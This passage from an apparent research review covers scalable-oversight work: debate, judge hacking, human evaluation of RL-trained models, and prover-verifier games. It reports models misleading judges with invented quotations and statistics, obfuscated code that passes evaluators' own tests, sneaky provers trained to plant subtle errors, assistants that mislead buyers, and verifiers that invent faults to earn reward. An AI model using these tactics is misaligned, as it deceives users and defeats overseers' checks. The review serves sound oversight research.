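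The protocol also rejects some honest provers' arguments. If the number really were prime, Bob could still give each subclaim 99.9%, and Alice would gain very little by showing that the right figure was 100%. The protocol cannot distinguish the true argument from the false one, so it rejects both. For completeness, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion is not greatly affected by small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. One stable argument is enough, even if she could also make many unstable ones. Soundness does not depend on stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol produces false negatives rather than false positives.

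An earlier version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), which led to an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Researchers have since begun trying to train models with the protocol.

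In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They measured this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide correctly. For a problem that a logic circuit of *s* gates can solve, that number is at most log₂(*s*) + 3, or no more than 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. More generally, debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

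A shortage of human attention is therefore unlikely to limit debate in principle. But because the judge reads so few bits, a single misreading can change the verdict.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most debate theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose replies define the correct answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model. Doubly-efficient debate also allows random replies, each drawn independently. Repetition can average out this noise, but not a systematic error, which a judge repeats every time the same question comes up. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the related point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

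According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that what matters is how the judge handles the claims a debater can steer the dispute towards. Suppose a judge errs on one in 10,000 simple questions, and a debate could end on any of a million. The judge would get about a hundred of those wrong. A more capable debater may be better at steering towards one of them, but a more capable opponent may also be better at steering away.

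Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the danger. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. With seven judges the figure falls to about 0.3%. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error depends on the number of judges *K*, the error rate of each judge *ε* and the average correlation between their errors *ρ*:

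variance = *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

If the judges' errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is divided by the number of judges, but if all the judges make the same errors, *ρ* is 1 and the panel is no better than one judge. In the study's tests, the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Carro and colleagues found the same weakness in panels of identical models that shared a false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and seven judges were no more reliable than three. Human panels did better when the researchers weighted votes by confidence, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. These tests don't settle whether juries stop judge hacking, because the debaters argued for assigned statements and didn't search for the jury's weak points.

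In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one model defends a claim while a person carries out a series of checks. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The proof of soundness requires upper limits on how often each check passes a false claim and on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both limits must hold whatever the model has said so far, since a persuasive model can influence which question the person asks next.

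In the matrix example, adding checks catches more false claims but can also reject more true ones. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 2% of checks. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim pass, so each check passes a false claim at most 52% of the time. At most 3.8% of false claims then pass five checks, while a true claim passes all five at least 90% of the time if the model answers every question properly. With ten checks, at most about 0.14% of false claims pass, but a true claim may pass only 82% of the time.

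Longer reviews also tire people and leave less effort for each check. But several small checks can work better than one large one, because a person may do each small check far more reliably. In the paper's matrix example, which uses assumed levels of mental effort, five random checks met the error targets and direct multiplication did not. The paper tested its protocol only with a second model as the verifier, so it did not measure how reliably people perform such checks.

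### When accuracy should fall, hold or rise

Judge accuracy should fall when a lone prover trains to convince a fixed judge that accepts some false solutions. If the prover's task is to defend wrong answers, its success rate can rise until it fools the judge on every problem with a false solution the judge would accept, however rare that solution is. The theorems do not show whether training a prover that chooses its own answers finds correct solutions or persuasive errors more easily.

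The false positive rate should stay within a fixed limit when the judge uses a sound check, or when an honest opponent can meet the requirements of a protocol such as doubly-efficient debate. Overall accuracy can also rise with capability in these settings, because better provers can prove true claims that the judge would otherwise have rejected for lack of evidence. Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs line by line, come close to being a sound check, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

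In an ordinary debate, the judge's accuracy should rise only if the critic keeps pace with the prover and the judge can use its criticism. Obfuscated arguments make it harder for the critic to keep pace, because even a critic as able as the prover may be unable to find the flaw. Stronger debaters could then make the judge less accurate. This could also happen if the judge falls below the minimum level of ability that Irving and Askell thought debate requires, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

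These results give no clear prediction for a prover trained only to produce correct answers, because its reward doesn't depend on the judge.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an experiment with image classifiers, matches part of this picture. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell as a lone agent grew more capable, but it stayed flat in debate. But debate barely did better than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random parts of the image. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting how far the other agent could exploit the judge, rather than by narrowing the dispute to a point the judge could settle, which the complexity argument relies on.

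## Human judges checking the work of one trained model

Two experiments from 2024 tested how accurately people could judge a single model's work before and after training. Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover only to get the right answer, a case the theory leaves open, while Wen and colleagues trained theirs to score well on an estimate of human approval. People became less accurate in both experiments, but for different reasons. Other researchers have since challenged Wen and colleagues' training setup.

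### Training for correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues started with a large model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly trained on human-written mathematics. They then trained it on grade-school word problems using ground-truth reinforcement learning. A small penalty for drifting from the original model was the only pressure to keep writing like a person.

The prover became much more accurate. It also began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer. At about 8,000 steps, they reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

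To measure the effect on readers, the researchers took solutions from the original model and from the prover after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They mixed these with solutions from checkability training, which also rewards a prover for convincing a small verifier. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgments, more than 200 each, with 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false. The researchers asked them to focus on the mathematics and be lenient about language. Contractors were paid the same whether or not they were right. They were never told which verdicts were wrong, so they had little chance to adapt to the prover's changing style.

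Contractors could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. With the trained prover's solutions, they were less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Kirchner and colleagues plot these results without stating the percentages in the text, but according to OpenAI's summary, contractors made "nearly twice as many errors" with the trained prover. If they originally misjudged about 10% of solutions, their accuracy fell by almost 10 percentage points, and if they misjudged about 20%, it fell by almost 20.

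The steep decline on problems the prover could not solve reliably matters most, because there are few errors to catch on problems it almost always gets right.

Some of the decline may have occurred because contractors ran out of time. The frog problem and its solution together contain more than 250 words and numbers, so reading them once at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute takes over a minute. Solutions that solve the problem several times over take even longer to read. Contractors might have understood many of these solutions if they had had time to finish them, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test a longer limit. Extra time would probably help less with the unintelligible solutions from late in training.

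The decline in measured accuracy may also partly reflect how solutions were scored. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they asked contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected garbled working with the right final answer would be marked wrong. Training produced more solutions of this kind, so measured accuracy could fall even if contractors accepted no more wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy but not separate rates of false positives and false negatives, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from contractors accepting wrong answers.

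A developer could also have stopped training earlier and kept a less accurate but more readable prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this but say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

### Training for human approval

Wen and colleagues used two much smaller models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages averaging roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output). Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

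For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's later verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). People's verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

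The evaluators had better conditions than Kirchner and colleagues' contractors. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the trained or the untrained model had produced an output.

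Correctness barely changed after training, but approval and errors both rose:

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

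The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the questions cannot explain the increase. But the reading evaluators were weak judges from the start, with an error rate above 40%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work, compared with 540 before training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not account for the result.

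Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer and then switching to the other. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On one question about open-access publishing, the model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

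The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that make a program easier to read. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

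### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a side effect of ordinary training, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the effect to serious bugs. In the reading task, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model usually lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward model never received the story, so it could not detect invented quotations. The model could therefore earn more reward almost only by sounding convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

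They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and let it reason step by step. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward increased, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. They tested only the general reward model on the reading task and did not repeat the human evaluations.

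Wen and colleagues replied that developers often have to shorten texts during training. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who do not have time to check a long document.

The human results still show that people can become worse judges when a model's training rewards arguments without checking them against the facts. However, they are weak evidence about how often ordinary approval training has this effect. They also provide little evidence about the effect of increasing capability, because the models became more persuasive without becoming much better at the tasks.

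### Neglected and exploited judges

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training did not reward the prover for misleading anyone, but it also gave almost no reward for staying readable. A judge who cannot follow a solution may reject a correct one or accept an incorrect one. When training instead rewards the judge's approval, the prover can learn to exploit the judge, and the main danger is that the judge will accept more incorrect solutions.

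The two problems may need different remedies. A neglected judge could benefit from any pressure on the model to write clearly, or from a second model that rewrites the solution. An exploited judge needs a way to check the claims. Clearer writing may not protect that judge, because the reading model's false arguments became easier to follow during training.

Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness, which allows a more direct comparison. People evaluated the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. The models became more accurate, while human approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the approval reward. In the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as disapproval. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident,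 and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

In the programming study, training for correctness alone did not make people worse at judging the work, contrary to Kirchner and colleagues' finding. One likely reason is that evaluators could run the programs instead of relying on reading them. A program also has to work as written, whereas a mathematical solution can become nonsense and still earn full reward for its last line. The programming evaluators had over ten times as long, and the model was much smaller, so the comparison cannot isolate any one of these possible causes.

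### Evidence from newer models

Both experiments used models that are now old, and researchers do not seem to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' before-and-after test on a newer model with human judges. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which builds on their work, leaves human evaluation to future studies. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently and sometimes use an AI judge instead of human readers.

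*RLHS* (2025) provides more recent evidence about training for approval. In its experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model acted as shopping assistants, while a larger model played the customer and compared their replies. The larger model gave feedback to one copy immediately after the conversation, and to the other only after learning more about how the purchase turned out. In a later test, 200 people had to ask an assistant about products whose features they could not see.

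Buyers rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers said they wanted to keep or return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

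Unlike Wen and colleagues' reading model, these assistants had access to the product information. The first one misled people even though it could often have told them the truth. The human test did not include an untrained assistant, so it shows how the effects of the two rewards differ but not whether training made the original model worse. In simulated conversations, however, customer satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell.

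A much larger study suggests the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made claims less accurate. These methods affected persuasion more than model size did. The study does not measure judge accuracy, because political opinions have no correct answers to score against, but it suggests that a model's training reward affects persuasion more than its general capability does.

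The closest recent evidence on correctness training concerns reasoning traces, the working that many current models write before they answer. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites obfuscated passages in the reasoning traces of deployed models, but its own tests used a weaker model, rather than a person, as the reader.

Human readers also struggle with such traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood traces from DeepSeek R1, a model trained largely with ground-truth reinforcement learning. The average rating was 3.46, compared with 4.56 for correct traces generated by an algorithm. Summaries of the R1 traces scored 4.55, so another model could make much of the same reasoning easier to read.

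Hard-to-read reasoning traces do not necessarily make people worse judges. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group.

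Palod and colleagues describe the traces as persuasive but not informative, yet in these figures people who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. With about 200 judgments in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The study compares people who saw a trace with people who did not, so it cannot show whether R1's training made its traces harder to judge.

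People judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time.

Companies often show users a summary or a separate explanation instead of the model's raw reasoning trace, so the trace can become unreadable while the text people judge stays short and orderly. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 present solutions in six formats. Its solutions to grade-school mathematics problems averaged about four steps, much shorter than the sprawling ones that Kirchner and colleagues' prover wrote.

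The 50 participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts. But they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step solutions, and they more often flagged correct work as wrong in the formats they preferred. Training a model to write in the formats people prefer could therefore make its mistakes harder to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect, and that people who missed errors often still reported high trust in the model.

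## Training a prover to satisfy a weaker verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a remedy for the loss of legibility in their correctness-trained prover. In checkability training, the prover gets a higher reward when its solution is correct and a much smaller model judges it correct. The small model stands in for a human reader and costs less than human ratings. Researchers can also vary its size to study how the method depends on the gap between judge and prover.

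### How checkability training works

The researchers took a standard set of grade-school word problems with known answers and added 100,000 synthetic ones from ChatGPT to avoid running short of training data. They randomly split the problems in half, using one half to train the verifier and the other to train the prover. As a result, the verifier never scores the prover on a problem from the verifier's own half.

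Training runs in rounds, and each round begins with the verifier. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half correct and half incorrect, and use the answer key to label them. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers trained so far instead.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions. It gives each solution *z* to a problem *x* a score *V*(*x*, *z*). If *c* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss for a pair of solutions is as follows (the paper's formula omits the first minus sign, which its description requires):

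loss = −log *σ*[(*V*(*x*, *z*₁) − *V*(*x*, *z*₂)) × sign(*c*₁ − *c*₂)] + *λV*(*x*, *z*)²

The logistic function *σ* turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the correct solution scores one point higher than the incorrect one, the probability is 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the first term is 1.31. The second term has a small weight *λ* and keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, adding any constant to all the verifier's scores for a problem would not change the loss.

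The prover then trains by reinforcement learning on its own half of the problems. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it has to explain a correct solution in detail. In the sneaky role, the prompt adds a "dishonest mode", in which the prover has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing out the flaw. The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer suits the role.

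Both models return to their original weights at the start of the next round, and only the accumulated solutions carry over. The verifier's labelled examples now include the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to look for different ones.

The verifier learns to rank solutions, so it has no fixed threshold for accepting one. The researchers therefore count the sneaky prover as successful when its incorrect solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones.

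### Three reward rules

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining correctness with the verifier's score:

- Signed relative convincingness first subtracts the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. A solution with an above-average score earns that score if it suits the role and loses it otherwise. Every other solution gets −1, whether or not it suits the role.
- Correctness-gated convincingness gives a solution its verifier score if it suits the role and −2 otherwise.
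- The third rule has no roles and rewards the verifier's score alone. The researchers call it "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and their scores average zero. The rules would reward them as follows:

| Solution | Verifier score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness | Score alone |
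|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, less convincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

In the helpful role, the correctness-gated rule always ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, as required by the theorem linking this game to completeness and soundness. Signed relative convincingness worked best in practice, even though it breaks this requirement by rewarding a fairly convincing wrong solution more than an unconvincing correct one.

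The researchers' explanation is that the correctness-gated rule lets the two roles' styles diverge. A sneaky prover can escape the −2 penalty by being wrong, and its accuracy fell quickly while its solutions became convincing only slowly. If sneaky solutions have a recognisable style and nearly all of them are wrong, the verifier can predict correctness from style without learning to check the mathematics. Signed relative convincingness gives both roles an incentive to write in whatever style the verifier currently rates as convincing, which probably keeps their styles closer together.

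To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With signed relative convincingness, the model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated rule, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers present that explanation as a hypothesis and say they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated rule.

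### Results for the helpful prover

The helpful prover solved more problems as the rounds went on, but its accuracy dipped towards the end of each round. One model played both roles, so training it to be wrong in one role may have made it less accurate in the other.

In the main human study, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the last round, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems. Overall, training therefore made the prover more capable without lowering human accuracy. The early rounds had presumably made the solutions harder to judge, since the contractors' accuracy started below its level for the original model and then rose to it.

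The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers attacked the verifier from each round with new provers trained only in the sneaky role, under each of the three reward rules. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, attacks fooled it only in the first round, and none succeeded in later rounds within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. These tests measure how much training an attacker needs, and a longer or different attack might still succeed.

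In another test, the researchers gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. It was correct more often with verifiers from later rounds, even in large pools, which are more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly.

### Results for the sneaky prover

The sneaky prover's early solutions could be absurd. One problem was to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% have been sold. A wrong solution that scored highly early in the second round included a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade" and a remark that women who sell it often have large families.

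Two rounds later, the errors were much harder to find. In another problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each person's share comes to $100 instead of $75. Every other step follows, so a reader has to redo the division to catch the error.

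Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The solutions had become mostly sound, with one bad step.

People also caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds, although they still caught a fairly large share. This result comes from the potentially flawed pilot study, which had only ten participants and showed them the rounds in order. The decline could be due to fatigue but not to practice, which should have made people better at the task. The main study did not include sneaky solutions, so it measured how well people catch the helpful prover's mistakes, not how well they do against a prover that is trying to fool them.

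The pilot also covered the third reward rule, in which the prover trains on the verifier's score alone. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers stopped when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Reaching that point generally took longer in later rounds. Human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but with ten participants the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

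Prompting alone can also produce a deceptive prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to graduate-level science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Haiku 4.5, questioned Sonnet for up to 12 rounds and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, the rate was 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither model had trained for this game, so the test does not show how often Haiku would accept wrong answers from a prover that had learned its weaknesses.

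### How small the verifier can be

Checkability training gave similar results with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. Outside that range, Kirchner and colleagues found two problems.

With a verifier that had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. In one sample, a prover asked for the age of Shawna's father wrote repeatedly about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions at all, in which case a clear argument scores no better than any other text the verifier happens to favor.

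A verifier as large as the prover had the opposite effect. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suggest this is because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, but they add that poor training settings could explain either failure.

These limits do not show what happens as provers improve. The researchers varied the verifier's size but kept the prover the same, so the smallest verifier may have failed because it was bad at school mathematics rather than because the gap between it and the prover was too wide. A stronger prover paired with a competent verifier might behave differently. The main human study used solutions from only one pairing, in which the verifier had 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. The evidence about readability at other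 verifier sizes comes from sample solutions and, for the equal-sized verifier, from the flawed pilot.

### The size of the legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues plot the two accuracies without stating them, but *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives them as 60% and 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, training for checkability improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. If both are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

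A developer who chose the checkable prover would therefore get wrong answers to about 40% of problems instead of 20%, but people would be better at telling which answers were wrong.

Some of the accuracy gap may come from this particular training method. The helpful prover shared its weights with a model that was learning to give wrong answers. The helpful prover's accuracy was still improving in later rounds, so further training might have narrowed the gap.

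### Separating the solver from the translator

In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried Kirchner and colleagues' idea of leaving the explanation to a separate model. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then kept it fixed while they trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check.

In its faithful role, the translator has to reach the same final answer as the solver. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier trains on solutions from all rounds so far, and the models restart from their original weights each round.

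Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters, for the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and ran eight rounds. They also built a version of the original game with the same models, and tested each system on 1,024 new problems:

| System | Accuracy |
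|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game recovered only 27% of the solver's gain over the original model, a tax of 34.7 points.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separation. The tax was much smaller when Kirchner and colleagues ran the original game on their own models, so Kim and Lee's version may be a weak baseline. Kim and Lee used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the correct answers. They also suggest that the ordinary prover may have done badly because it could not reason privately before writing its proof. If so, a single model that could reason privately first might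 avoid much of the tax.

Keeping the solver's accuracy is also the easier part of the task, since a translator could do it by copying out the solution. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check, which is the harder part. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong proofs, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool, but Kim and Lee do not report how often it accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones. They had no human judges evaluate the translations, but they read samples themselves and found that the translations became shorter and better structured. With an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, they saw little improvement.

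One sample shows why a shorter solution is not always easier to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The untrained translator calculates that the library lent 126 books today, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates the 126, leaves out the addition and answers 168. The sneaky translator takes the same steps but answers 126. A reader who follows the working line by line would find the wrong answer better supported than the correct one, and would have to reread the question to notice that the answer should be the total.

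The translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. For a wrong answer, the reward is −2 if the translation's verifier score is below average, and minus the standardised score if it is above average. Each batch contains only four translations, so a standardised score cannot exceed about 1.7. Even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one, and the highest reward goes to one slightly more convincing than average. Training thus partly rewards the translator for presenting the solver's mistakes well, and relies on the verifier to reject them. People reading the translations might accept more wrong answers than they would from the solver's rougher working, so the lack of a human test is a serious gap.

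### Answer keys, easy problems and rewritten proofs

Both methods need an answer key to label the verifier's examples and to reward the prover or translator. A developer who has a key for every problem can already use it to train for correctness. Checkability training is most useful if a model that learns to write clearly on problems with known answers also writes clearly on problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this but could not test it, because they trained on only one dataset. They suggest that future verifiers could learn from other signals, such as whether several solutions agree. The method does not, however, require people to rate solutions for clarity.

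The problems were also easy, and their solutions followed a standard pattern. Almost any adult could check them with enough time, and a small model can learn to spot the common mistakes. An advanced proof might rely on ideas that the verifier has never encountered. Smaller steps could help, but they might make the proof too long to read.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* offers indirect evidence from harder tasks. It analyses 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two weak models received longer and longer opening portions of each trace, and the study measured how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness.

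The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and left the most useful traces. The correlation between the models' overall rankings for accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with just 12 models. The models also differ in much more than accuracy, so the comparison cannot show that training for correctness caused the difference in usefulness. Usefulness partly predicted how well weak models could check mathematical and logical traces, but less so when the reasoning depended on facts.

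Another objection to translation is that the translated proof may not reflect how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their measure of faithfulness compares only the final answers. This may not matter for a mathematical problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which describes how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when people need to know why a model made a recommendation, since a tidy justification could leave out the real reason.

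Using a separate translator may still be safer than training a model's own reasoning to look good, which Kirchner and colleagues warn could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, the solver's reasoning isn't trained to satisfy the verifier, so developers can still inspect it.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In checkability training, the prover sends one message and the verifier scores it. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue that this format limits what the verifier can learn. They prove that the single-message game's stable outcomes no longer correspond to valid proof systems once the theory's restrictions on the players are relaxed. In their own game, the verifier can question the prover over several turns, and the players are scored on their worst case instead of their average. They prove that this game's stable outcomes correspond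 to valid proof systems.

The researchers tested several protocols for checking code, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Each programming problem had one correct solution and one with a subtle bug, which typically changed only seven characters. They trained both models for eight rounds on examples in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every protocol did better than training a verifier without a prover. In the two best protocols, the verifier questioned either one prover or two provers that could not communicate with each other. Each raised accuracy by about 11%.

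Part of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. The verifier that trained alone began by rejecting most programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made it reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose considerably, while the effect on the interactive protocols was small and mixed. Their study also compares protocols rather than provers of different strengths, so it does not show whether a more capable prover would have helped or misled the verifier.

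They warn that such games train a powerful model "to at least partially deceive or mislead the weaker verifier". The warning also applies to checkability training, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. A developer who releases the helpful prover therefore also releases a model that was trained to write convincing errors.

### Verifiers as capable as the prover

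More recent work often uses a verifier of about the same strength as the prover. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. The prover then trained on the verifier's scores.

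The researchers noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. With this check, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

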